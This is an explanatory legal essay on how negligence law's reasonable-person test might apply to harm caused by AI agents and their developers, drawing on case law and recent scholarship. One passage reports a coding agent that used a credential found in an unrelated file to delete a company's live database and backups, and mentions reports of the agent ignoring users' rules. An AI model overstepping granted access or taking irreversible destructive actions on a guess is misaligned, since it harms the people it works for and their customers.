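# A Reasonable-Agent Standard for the Duty of Care of AI Developers

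## How negligence law decides whether someone was careful enough

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or a payment account. When an agent injures someone or destroys their property, the victim needs a person or a company to sue. The most general ground for suing is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Courts in the English-speaking world have long measured care by comparing the defendant with an imagined "reasonable person" in the same circumstances. A reasonable-agent standard adapts that comparison to harm that AI agents cause.

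Several such standards have been proposed, and they differ in what a court would examine. Under some, the court would compare the agent's behaviour with that of a careful human or another machine. Others, including the Reasonable Agent Standard that Yiheng Yao proposed in June 2026, focus on the agent's design. Still others focus on the conduct of the developer, the company that built the model or agent. A deployer, who puts the agent into service, and a user, who gives it a task, may also have been careless. All the proposals start from ordinary negligence law, which in the United States is mostly made by judges and varies somewhat from state to state.

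### What a victim has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure people in the victim's position, and breached it by taking too little care. The breach must have caused harm of a kind for which courts award compensation. California jurors get a shorter list, which omits duty because judges decide it. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the plaintiff (the person suing) must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

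Parties seldom dispute whether the defendant owed a duty of care. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, describes a modern trend towards a very broad duty not to create unreasonable risks to others. There are still exceptions. A passer-by has no duty to rescue a stranger, and some courts might accept that a developer who offers a free public service owes no duty to distant victims whom nobody could have foreseen.

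The damage requirement probably matters more for software. Dangerous conduct that injures nobody gives no one a claim, and courts often refuse to compensate financial loss, such as lost profits, that comes without bodily injury or property damage. A software agent's typical accident is a lost file or a bad payment, so some victims may not meet this requirement however careless the developer was.

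Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and that it was not too remote or unforeseeable a result of that carelessness. Suppose a victim complains that an agent deleted files without asking permission. If the evidence shows that the user would have clicked "approve" without reading, the failure to ask did not cause the loss.

Courts use the reasonable person to decide the element of breach, which is whether the defendant was careful enough. A defendant who owed a duty and caused terrible harm is not liable for negligence if they met the standard of care, the level of care the law requires. The judge states the standard and the jury applies it. Under California's official jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), people are negligent if they do something that a reasonably careful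 person in their position would not do, or fail to do something that such a person would do.

### The reasonable person

Law students usually learn this test from *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case decided in 1837. The defendant had built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to two cottages the plaintiff owned. For five weeks people warned him that it might catch fire by itself. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he replied that "he would chance it". Instead he made a chimney through the hay, which may have made matters worse. The stack burst into flames, and the fire spread to his own barn and stables and then to the cottages, which it destroyed.

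The defendant's lawyer argued that a man who honestly follows his own best judgment should not be liable for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". He also argued that the prudence of an ordinary man was too uncertain a measure to guide a jury. Chief Justice Tindal thought a best-judgment test would be more uncertain, because judgment varies from person to person as much as the length of their feet. Such a test would "leave so vague a line as to afford no rule at all". He noted that juries had long applied the standard of the prudent man in disputes over borrowed and entrusted goods, and thought they could also apply it in a case about a haystack. The court upheld the verdict against the defendant.

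Lawyers call the test objective because the jury compares what the defendant did with what a careful person would have done, and sincerity and limited ability are no excuse. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) notes that law teachers commonly present the case as the origin of the modern test, though Tindal himself believed he was extending a settled rule to new facts. Applied to AI, the test requires an unpaid hobbyist who trains a model to know what any reasonably prudent model-builder would know. Choi draws this conclusion but adds that a reasonable model-builder need not adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice.

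Negligence law adjusts the standard of care for children. Under New Mexico's jury instruction, NMOneSource's *13-1605. Ordinary care of minor*, jurors compare the child with a reasonably careful minor of the same age, mental capacity and experience. This adjustment doesn't apply when the minor takes on an adult activity such as driving, where other people have to rely on ordinary competence.

The standard for experts is stricter, and it is also a different kind of standard. A jury compares a surgeon with competent surgeons, usually with the help of expert witnesses, and looks at what members of the profession in good standing actually do. Where a profession has rival schools of thought, following a minority school can count as due care. Choi suggests that this customary standard may suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonableness, because their methods are still changing quickly and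 differ from one application to the next. But Hurwitz and Lu observe that courts mostly reserve the professional standard for self-regulating professions, whose members need a licence and can lose it, and the computer scientists who build AI systems don't need one. Unless that changes, courts will probably hold AI developers to the ordinary reasonableness standard.

### Weighing a precaution against the risk

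The best-known attempt to make "reasonable" more exact came from a case about a barge that sank in New York harbour. On 4 January 1944, a group of barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier. One of them, the *Anna C*, came to rest against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in its hull, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee, the man employed to look after it, had gone ashore the evening before.

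Had the barge's owner been careless in leaving her unattended? Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, looked through the earlier cases and found no general rule. He explained why there could not be one: the answer depends on three quantities that change with the place and the weather. They are the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting the precaution is negligent when

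B < P × L

that is, when the precaution costs less than the harm to be expected without it. Hand put no figures into the formula. A bargee cannot be a prisoner on his barge, he reasoned, but the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and the January days were short, so that hasty and careless work on the moorings was to be expected. The owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, and it bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

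An invented example shows how the formula would work for an AI agent. A firm tells an agent to cut its cloud-computing bill. The agent finds a large block of storage that nobody has opened for months and deletes it. The block held a customer's backups, and their loss costs $3 million. The developer could have built in a confirmation gate, which requires the agent to describe a high-risk action and get approval before taking it. In this example, the gate costs $20,000 a year, and without it the chance of such a loss is 2% a year.

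If the gate lowers the chance from 2% to 0.5%, it prevents an expected loss of 0.015 × $3,000,000 = $45,000 a year. That is more than twice its cost, so leaving it out is careless. If users approve nearly everything without reading it, the gate might lower the chance by only 0.3 percentage points. It would then prevent an expected loss of 0.003 × $3,000,000 = $9,000 a year, which is less than its cost, so leaving it out is not careless under the formula. The gate breaks even if it lowers the chance by two-thirds of a percentage point.

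The relevant figure is the harm the gate would prevent, which can be much smaller than the whole risk. Without a gate the expected loss is $60,000 a year, and anyone who compared the gate's $20,000 cost with that sum would conclude that the developer must install even a gate that hardly works. The distinction made little difference in the case of the *Anna C*, because a bargee on board would almost certainly have prevented the sinking. It can decide a case about software safeguards, so the parties would need evidence of how often a gate stops a bad deletion.

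Courts seldom do this kind of calculation. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, found that Hand mentioned the formula in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and on Wright's reading never used it to decide whether anyone had been negligent. Standard jury instructions almost never include it. Federal appeals courts cited *Carroll Towing* 57 times up to July 2002, and 25 of those citations came from the court on which Richard Posner, the formula's leading advocate, sat.

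Wright also has a moral objection. Under the formula, it doesn't matter who bears the risk and who benefits, but most people think it wrong to put others in substantial danger merely for one's own profit, even when the profit exceeds the expected harm. In the backup example, the firm keeps the savings and its customer loses the data. A jury that shared Wright's objection might call the missing gate careless even if the gate would have saved only $9,000 a year. The formula's three factors have lasted better than its arithmetic. The newsletter fathomai, explaining negligence to people who work on AI policy, lists likelihood, severity and the burden of precautions as factors that courts consider.

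### Common practice and statutes

A developer without a confirmation gate might reply that hardly anyone else has one either. Tugboat owners made a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case Hand decided. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia met a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. An evening broadcast had forecast worsening winds, and four other tows had already taken shelter. The two tugs missed the broadcast because their radios, which were the masters' own, weren't working. Only one towing company regularly supplied its tugs with radios.

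The court still held the tugs liable. Hand wrote that what a trade usually does is in most cases what prudence requires, but that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts have the last word. A working radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave tugs warnings they could get no other way. The facts did not really test the principle, as Hand himself remarked, because some tugs had radios and some did not. There was no custom to overrule, so the court could side with the more careful owners. A court could reason the same way about a market in which some agents ask before deleting data and others do not.

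Common practice is therefore evidence of care, but not a defence in itself. Hurwitz and Lu examined 107 reported cases involving industry standards, a sample they do not present as complete. Compliance with a standard almost never decided a case in the defendant's favour, and non-compliance was rarely enough on its own to lose it. They expect compliance to protect AI developers even less. Custom deserves weight because it reflects what a trade has learned from its accidents, and a new field has few such lessons to draw on.

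Unlike custom, a statute can settle whether someone was negligent. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking certain laws counts as negligence, and the court doesn't ask what a reasonable person would have done. A standard example is driving at night without the lights that the law requires. Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law, the doctrine applies if the statute was designed to protect against the type of accident that happened, the victim belongs to the class of people it protects, and the defendant has no excuse. Acceptable excuses include that the defendant made a reasonable attempt to comply, that the requirements were presented confusingly, or that obeying would have been more dangerous than disobeying. If a legislature required agents to get approval before deleting stored data, in order to protect the data's owners, the lack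 of an approval step in the backup case would establish breach regardless of the cost-benefit calculation. The customer would still have to prove causation and damage.

Not every broken rule has this effect. In *Brown v. Shyne*, a 1926 New York case that Hurwitz and Lu discuss, a patient sued an unlicensed practitioner, and the court refused to infer careless treatment from the missing licence. Courts would probably respond similarly if a developer failed to file a form with a regulator. Statutes set minimum requirements, so a defendant who meets them can still be negligent unless the legislature has expressly provided otherwise.

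### Liability without carelessness

Strict liability and product liability are alternatives to negligence. Under strict liability, defendants are liable for harm they cause, whether or not they were careless. American law once applied it to aviation, when flying was new and its risks were poorly understood. Product liability makes commercial sellers liable for injuries caused by defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its own blueprint, as with a soda bottle that explodes, and the maker is liable however careful it was. Courts judge a design either by what consumers would expect or by weighing its risks against its usefulness, often by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. A warning is defective when a better one would have prevented harm that the design could not reasonably have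 removed. Choi notes that, in practice, most of product liability has moved back towards a test of reasonableness. For the deleted backups, the alternative design would be the same agent with a gate, and the gate's burden and effect would be the same as under negligence. It is also unsettled whether an AI system counts as a "product" when its maker keeps changing and servicing it after release.

### Why agents are hard for this scheme

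In the older cases, a person made the decision that the court judged. One man left his haystack standing, and a barge worker went ashore. In the backup example, no person decided to delete the backups. The user asked only for a smaller bill, and the developer built a general-purpose tool without predicting that it would treat this customer's backups as waste. The agent chose to delete them, but it has no money and owes no legal duty.

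Selbst (2020) argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that no theory of negligence makes people liable for harm they could not have prevented by taking greater care. He was writing mainly about tools that advise a human, such as medical software that recommends a treatment to a doctor. Such tools are useful because they find patterns that people cannot see, which is also why people cannot tell when the tools are wrong. Errors then become a statistical property of the technology rather than anyone's fault, and the injured go uncompensated. An agent that acts without waiting for a human decision leaves the user even less opportunity to be careful when it acts.

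Choi is less worried, at least about developers, because carelessness can lie in an earlier decision. A developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible for what it does, and the exact manner of the injury doesn't matter so long as its general nature was foreseeable. At least one court has allowed a roughly similar claim to proceed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, the negligence claim rested on the allegation, as fathomai reports it, that the developers knew of the product's dangers when they released it. Whether the deletion of the backups was foreseeable is arguable, because it depends on how specifically one describes the loss. Hardly anyone would have predicted that this customer would lose its files on this day, but it is much easier to foresee that an agent with a savings target and permission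 to delete things would eventually delete something valuable. The firm that granted the permission could have foreseen that as well as the developer.

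## Carrying the reasonable-person test over to AI agents

In the backup example, the outcome can depend on where a court looks for carelessness. It could examine the agent's act, asking whether a careful person with the same task would have deleted the storage. It could examine the agent's design, asking whether the agent had certain safeguards, such as a confirmation gate. Or it could examine the developer's care in building, testing and supervising the agent.

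### Three verdicts on one deletion

Nobody had opened the storage for months, but people rarely open backups, and a careful technician would have found out whose files they were before deleting them. The deletion was therefore careless. The design also fails if the standard requires approval before irreversible actions, because the agent had no approval step. But the developer may still have been careful. If users would approve nearly everything without reading it, the burden of an approval step would exceed the expected harm it prevented, and the developer could leave it out under Hand's formula.

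With slightly different facts, the agent's act could meet the standard even though the developer was careless. If the customer had labelled the block "temporary, safe to delete", a careful technician would probably have deleted it too. Suppose the developer had also found in its own tests that the agent deleted storage whatever the label said, and had released it anyway. That would be careless, but the customer would probably lose on causation, because an agent that took proper account of labels would also have deleted the block.

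Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, point out that an AI agent may take reckless risks because its developer designed it badly or because it copies a reckless user's attitude to risk. In the second case, the agent works as intended and the user looks like the careless party, unless a reasonable developer would have limited how much risk a user could choose.

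Something close to the backup example happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes car-rental software. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both PocketOS's live database and its backups. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars. Railway later restored the data.

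The agent's act looks careless, because it guessed what the command would do and used a key that nobody had given it for that purpose. But TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, focused more on the surrounding systems. Railway's interface let a single command erase a volume and its backups without confirmation, and the key carried broad permissions. These are mostly design faults in a product that the agent's developer did not make. Crane also cited earlier reports of Cursor ignoring its users' rules, which are relevant to what its developer should have known. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway afterwards extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, a precaution that helps however badly an agent behaves.

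### The argument from analogy

Why would anyone judge software by a standard made for people? The usual argument is an analogy with three premises:

1. Courts already judge people by their outward conduct and not by their state of mind.
2. AI agents now do things that courts would judge in this way if a person did them.
3. Like harms deserve like treatment.

On this argument, courts can judge what AI agents do by an objective standard and have a person or company pay for the harm.

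*Vaughan v. Menlove* supports the first premise, since the court did not excuse the haystack's owner for following his own best judgment. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, finds the same approach in contract law. In a 1907 case, an employee said he would quit unless the company renewed his contract, and its president told him to go ahead and not to worry. The president later said he had never meant to renew, but the court held the company to what a reasonable listener would have understood. More recently, a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for false information its chatbot gave customers. On Rane's reading, it made no difference whether the chatbot was joking or hallucinating, because customers had reasonably believed it.

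Rane writes for AI researchers and is more interested in how systems should behave than in who should be liable. Intelligence and reasonableness are separate qualities in people, and Rane thinks research has concentrated on intelligence. Developers count a model's mistakes but seldom study what kind they are, or whether a person could understand them, work around them and limit the damage. Two storage agents might have the same error rate even though one keeps useless duplicates and the other deletes live customer data, a difference a juror would recognize.

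A developer cannot excuse an accident by saying that its model was known to be erratic. Rane compares this to the case of the haystack's owner, whose limited intelligence was no defence, and to a 1949 case in which a company had a young man clean its coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A gasoline-soaked rat ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The company was liable because an explosion was the kind of accident to expect, even though nobody could have predicted the rat. Rane regards erratic behaviour in a model as a foreseeable risk in the same way.

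The second premise becomes easier to accept as agents improve. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, expect agents to become increasingly capable of actions that would be illegal if humans performed them. Legislators have started using the same comparison, as Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". New York's RAISE Act has similar wording. Both statutes use the human comparison to describe the danger and place the duty on the developer.

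For the third premise, the legal scholar Chagal-Feferkorn gives the example of a patient who receives a wrong diagnosis from either a physician or an algorithm. The injury can be the same, but quite different rules may govern the two claims because courts have traditionally treated algorithms as mere tools.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, develop the analogy into a general approach. They start by observing that many legal rules require the person who caused harm to have had a certain intention, and that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. A company could therefore escape such a rule by using a program in place of a person.

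Ayres and Balkin propose to close the gap in two ways that the law already uses for people and corporations. Courts can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or they can apply an objective standard and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care of these people even where a human who did the same thing would be liable only for acting recklessly or on purpose. Stricter duties would stay as they are, so a firm that used AI to do a trustee's work would owe the same very high standard of care as a human trustee.

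Ayres and Balkin argue for dropping the mental element because the reason for it does not apply to programs. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. This rule protects people who might otherwise keep quiet for fear of being sued. A program has no liberty to protect and no fear of lawsuits. Listeners do have an interest in hearing what it produces, but Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' interests do not shield a human speaker from liability for defaming someone with the required state of mind.

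Most of the liability Ayres and Balkin describe concerns the conduct of people. Users would be liable for what an agent does on their behalf, as employers are for employees. People would also be liable for training or supervising a program badly, or for hosting one that a reasonable person would know to be dangerous. In their main example, a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. Ayres and Balkin reject the comparison with a careless journalist, because journalists are supposed to check sources before publishing and language models, as they describe them, do not work that way. They instead compare the model to a defective product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering harmful output, testing and updating.

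### Blame, deterrence and who pays

In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) notes the difficulty that liability requires an injurious act, only people act, and algorithms are not people. An agent also has no money to lose, and nobody can sensibly reproach it. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation after the PocketOS deletion, it produced an apology for guessing instead of checking. Live Science points out that such text reflects patterns in the training data and the conversation, not an understanding of what went wrong.

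This matters less than it may seem, because the objective test never depended much on blame. People can fail it while doing their honest best. Deterrence can work through whoever pays damages, since a developer who has to pay can retrain the agent or restrict its permissions. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts can treat AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to people or firms without making the system a legal person. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), California's AB 316 already stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence.

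But if it is people who have both the money and the ability to improve things, it is less clear why a court should judge the agent's act at all. Ramakrishnan thinks judging the agent can be misleading. Suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made the answer up, a court might call it negligent, by analogy with a professional who invents facts. If it took the answer from an unreliable database that its developer supplied, a court would have to ask whether the model should have trusted its developer. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd that the developer's liability should depend on that. The example also shows a weakness in the first premise, because even a standard that ignores intent depends on what someone in that position could have known, which is often unclear for a model.

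Judging the AI's act could also distort developers' choice of precautions. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer who wants to keep a dangerous hacking capability from malicious users. It can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or it can verify users' identities before giving them access. If the developer pays whenever the model behaves carelessly, it has a reason to prefer training, even where identity checks would prevent at least as much misuse.

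Employment law gives defenders of the analogy a good reply. An employer is liable for an employee's careless acts at work, however well it chose and trained the employee. If one of the firm's own technicians had carelessly deleted the backups, the customer could have sued the firm without proving that its managers were at fault. If courts looked only at the firm's own care, the firm could reduce its liability by replacing the technician with an AI agent. Ayres and Balkin argue that, in general, nobody should obtain a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. This argument is stronger against the firm than against the developer, because the technician worked for the firm, and the college that trained him would not have been liable for his mistake.

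The reply also shows that the third premise needs a qualification. Negligence law compensates only for harms that someone's carelessness caused, so it can treat similar harms differently. The customer must therefore show that the wrongs are similar too, or else rely on a rule of strict liability.

### Human limits and community judgment

The reasonable person gets tired and can be in only one place at a time, and Hand allowed for this in the case of the *Anna C*. An agent needs no sleep and could probably have read the whole access history of the deleted storage in seconds. If jurors excused it for skipping a check that a person would find too tedious, its developer would benefit from an allowance for a human weakness that the agent does not have.

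In *Just Strict Liability*, Tilley (2022) makes a deeper objection, that care depends on a human kind of attention. People notice others, predict their behavior from what they have absorbed by living in a community, and adjust in time to avoid hurting them. Software can only approximate this. On Tilley's account, someone who gives a machine work that needs this attention gives up the ability to take care of the people affected, and wrongs them if they get hurt, even if the machine is safe on average. Tilley would therefore apply negligence where AI assists a person who stays in control, as in a car with driver assistance, and strict liability where it replaces the person, as in a driverless car. Older cases fit this pattern. Early twentieth-century courts refused to class cars with dynamite and ferocious animals, because a car had a driver controlling it. In 1948 the Supreme Court of California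 applied strict liability to fumigation with cyanide gas, which tends to leak however carefully the exterminator works.

Tilley wrote about the systems of 2022, and the prediction that AI will always struggle to understand social context looks much weaker now. The moral claim doesn't depend on that prediction, since people could owe each other human attention however good the machines become. But the claim counts against any reasonable-agent standard, because if it is right, a court judging an unsupervised agent should not ask about reasonable care at all.

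The reasonable person also represents a community's judgment, but people disagree about what "reasonable" means. *The Reasonableness Machine* (Sheppard, 2021), which considers whether a computer could apply the test in place of a jury, sets out several readings. Reasonable conduct might be what people do on average, or conduct that satisfies Hand's formula, social convention or morality. Hand's formula is probably the easiest to carry over, because one can estimate costs and risks whether a person or a machine acts. Convention is harder, because people have had little time to settle what they expect of agents. Sheppard warns that replacing jurors with a machine would remove a long-valued form of democratic participation. A reasonable-agent standard avoids this loss because human jurors would still judge the agent's behaviour.

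Building community judgment into the agent is harder. Rane gives the example of software that searches drone footage of African national parks for poachers. Farmers along the park borders often have to shoot predators that attack their livestock, and a system built in an American laboratory is unlikely to account for this. A jury could hear evidence about local practice after an accident, but a developer who sells one agent worldwide has to anticipate such differences.

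### Uneven skill and the baseline problem

Uneven skill is not a new problem for courts. A brilliant surgeon may be a poor driver, so courts apply the professional standard only to the surgery. In people, however, skill at one task is good evidence of skill at closely related ones. Someone who can rebuild a company's database, for example, almost certainly knows not to delete it on a guess.

That inference is much less safe for AI. Ramakrishnan describes current models as unreliable in many respects, yet arguably better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. An ordinary programmer is too low a standard for an agent that looks for vulnerabilities, but the same agent may fall below that standard when it cleans up storage. Negligence law's adjustment for children offers little help, because it relies on age and experience as a rough guide to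 what to expect of a child across many activities.

Ramakrishnan calls the difficulty of finding a suitable comparison the baseline problem. It hardly arises for intentional wrongs. If an agent hires a hitman, a court can easily recognise conduct that would be an intentional tort in a human. Ramakrishnan also thinks, contrary to Ayres and Balkin, that an agent that pursues goals has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Carelessness is harder to identify. A court can sometimes plausibly say that a model gave too little weight to a risk. But a model may also produce a medical diagnosis with no reasoning that anyone can follow, and it is then unclear what being careful would have meant.

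Ramakrishnan argues that calling a model negligent if it makes more errors than some statistical baseline can become circular. Suppose that nearly all competent doctors use one model to diagnose a certain illness. The model misdiagnoses a patient, who sues its developer. A court that compared the model's error rate with the doctors' would find them about the same, because the doctors get their diagnoses from the model, so the model would pass however often it was wrong.

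Many tasks have no baseline. Ramakrishnan imagines a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and malfunctions, burning the house down. No human occupation is a natural comparison, and other AI agents are not obviously one either. The court would have to decide whether to compare the assistant with systems that have the same architecture, use the same computing power or do the same job. It would also have to decide whether to count only the model or also the software around it, which another company may have written. Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to choose.

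Defenders can answer the circularity objection by using the error rate of doctors who work without the model as the baseline, which would work for some years, until too few such doctors were left. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes a combined rate for humans and AI engaged in the same type of conduct, which gives a baseline even when few comparable algorithms exist. The combined rate would not help with the burnt house, because the type of conduct is hard to identify in that case.

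A better answer is that reasonable care has never been defined by statistics. Rane observes that the reasonable person doesn't text while driving, even though the average person may occasionally do so. The court in *Vaughan v. Menlove* could judge the defendant's care without knowing how often haystacks catch fire. Likewise, jurors in the backup case would not need an error rate to decide what a careful person would have checked before deleting the files. This answer works where people do the same task and can follow the steps the agent took. It helps little with the unexplained diagnosis and only slightly more with the house.

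### What survives the transfer

Comparing an AI agent with a careful person is most useful as evidence about the agent's developer. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should ultimately judge whether the developer behaved reasonably in releasing a model that might act dangerously. But under the proposed "malfunction doctrine", a victim who showed that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury, which could find the developer careless without further evidence, such as expert testimony. This would extend an old rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which an accident can itself be evidence of negligence if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from carelessness.

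Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction. One covers behaviour that would be seriously unlawful if a human did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort. The backup deletion probably falls outside that definition, since the firm had allowed the agent to delete things and the agent made a mistake. The other covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. The deletion fits this better, because hardly anyone who asks for a smaller cloud bill expects to lose a customer's files. The customer could then reach a jury without finding an expert to explain how the developer had trained the agent. The developer could still present its test results and its reasons for leaving out the gate, and the jury could decide that it had been careful.

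## Judging what the agent did against people and other machines

To judge the deletion of the backups as an act, a court would need something to compare it with. Legal scholars have proposed a reasonable person, a reasonable machine, and the combined accident record of everyone who does the same work. They mostly had driverless cars in mind. Cars are unusually easy to compare this way because people and machines drive the same streets and the police record crashes.

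### Abbott's reasonable computer

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, starts from a seemingly perverse incentive. A machine costs more in damages than a person who causes the same harm, even if the machine would cause less harm overall. This is because a victim run over by a company's driver has to prove carelessness, whereas the maker of a driverless car faces strict liability for defects, which is easier to establish.

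Abbott would release the maker from strict liability once it proved that its machine was probably safer, on average, than a person. A victim would then have to show that the machine's act was negligent, meaning that a reasonable person in its place would have acted differently. The quality of the design would no longer matter, but the maker would still pay any damages.

The change would cover only machines that take over a task a person could do. If a crane operator drops a steel frame on a passer-by, the operator was careless. If the crane tips over in normal use, its maker is strictly liable, and Abbott would keep that rule because no person could do a crane's job. But if a computer runs the crane and drops the frame in the wrong place, Abbott would have courts judge it as they would judge the operator.

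Part of the case for this change is arithmetic. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles and a driverless car causes one per billion. If a person and such a car each drive 10 billion miles, 110 people die. Making the car ten times safer would reduce the total to 101, while replacing the human driver with a second car of the existing model would reduce it to 20. Abbott concludes that once machines are much safer than people, getting people to use them matters more than improving them further.

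This assumes that liability is what holds automation back. As Choi notes, most of product liability has already moved back towards reasonableness, so makers would gain less from the switch than Abbott thinks. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 under the existing rules, though the company might have grown faster under more lenient rules.

Makers would also have to achieve the safety they predicted. If a company predicted one death per 200 million miles and victims showed that its cars had caused one per 50 million, Abbott would return the company to strict liability, even if its prediction had been honest.

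Abbott would eventually judge people against machines. Suppose a driver doing 40 miles an hour hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead. Today the driver may escape liability if a reasonable person could not have stopped in time. Under Abbott's rule, the driver would be liable if the child's family showed that the same model of car stops in about 100 feet under automated control. People could still drive, but at their own risk. Negligence law already holds people with slow reflexes or poor judgment to a standard they may be unable to meet, and the new rule would do the same to nearly everyone. It would not apply if no suitable machine existed, if the defendant could not get or reasonably afford one, or if there was an overriding reason to keep a human in charge, such as a regulation.

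Abbott rejects the simpler rule that a reasonable person lets the machine drive, because of cases like this one. Suppose a self-driving car is ten times safer than a person in general but only half as safe on ice. A woman driving herself skids on black ice, through no fault by human standards. The simpler rule makes her liable for having driven at all, although the machine would probably have crashed too.

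### Allowing for the differences

Chagal-Feferkorn (2021), in *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?*, observes that several scholars had called for a "reasonable algorithm" standard but nobody had worked out how to apply one. Chagal-Feferkorn has some sympathy with the idea and had warned in earlier work that different rules for people and algorithms may produce anomalous results. It isn't obvious that reasonableness suits self-learning systems, which have strengths and weaknesses that people do not, but Chagal-Feferkorn concludes that it generally does if the standard accounts for these differences.

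It is hard to say which differences between people and machines should count. A driverless car watches every direction at once, so it may be careless if it hits a cyclist who would have been in a human driver's blind spot. The same car might misread a police officer's hand signal that any driver would understand. If a court excused the error because machines find hand signals difficult, it would be making the allowance that the haystack's owner was refused. If it made no such allowance, the machine would have to perform each task as well as people or other machines, whichever do it better. That standard is demanding, though perhaps not unfair to a company that chose where to use the machine.

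### A combined rate for people and machines

Diamantis counts injuries to avoid having to imagine a reasonable machine. Comparing a machine only with people would set too low a bar, because machines can and should outperform people at many tasks. The comparison therefore uses a combined injury rate for people and other machines, however few of those machines there are.

Suppose n actors, human and AI, engage in the same activity. Actor i does an amount mᵢ of it, such as a number of miles driven, and causes cᵢ injuries. The benchmark is

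R = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

and an AI system j that injures someone is negligent if

cⱼ / mⱼ > R

The benchmark is the average of everyone's rates, weighted by how much of the activity each of them does. The invented figures below show the same market at two dates and count every crash as one injury.

| | Miles, early (millions) | Crashes, early | Miles, later (millions) | Crashes, later | Crashes per million miles |
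|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 900 | 1,800 | 500 | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| System A | 80 | 80 | 480 | 480 | 1.00 |
| System B | 20 | 39 | 20 | 39 | 1.95 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1,919 | 1,000 | 1,519 | 1.919, later 1.519 |

At the early date, System A passes easily. System B is slightly safer than human drivers but fails, because its rate of 1.95 crashes per million miles is above the benchmark of 1.919. By the later date, System A has taken over many of the humans' miles, which lowers the benchmark to 1.519 even though nobody drives any better or worse. A new system with 1.6 crashes per million miles would have passed at the early date but now fails.

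Diamantis regards this tightening as an advantage because the standard becomes stricter as AI improves. Courts reasoned similarly about the tugs without working radios, whose owners could not rely on what had once been normal. Another advantage, according to Diamantis, is that firms would have an incentive to release "all and only algorithms that make us safer overall", but this is true only if a new system replaces a representative mix of the drivers already on the road. In the worked figures, the newcomer would cause 0.4 fewer crashes for every million miles it took over from human drivers, yet its maker would be liable. A system with 1.4 crashes per million miles would pass at the later date, but it would cause 0.4 more crashes per million miles if it took its customers from System A.

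System B also fails by less than one crash. It had 39 crashes in 20 million miles, compared with 38.4 at the benchmark rate. Chance alone can easily move a count of this size by six in either direction, and the 95% confidence interval for System B's true rate runs from about 1.4 to 2.7 crashes per million miles. A court could require a statistically significant difference, but then small fleets would almost never fail if the victim had the burden of proof, and almost never pass if the company had it.

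### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires the government to publish safety principles intended to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Officials will use these principles to decide whether to authorise a vehicle, so the principles do not determine who pays after a crash. They are still the most detailed official attempt so far to define the standard a machine should match.

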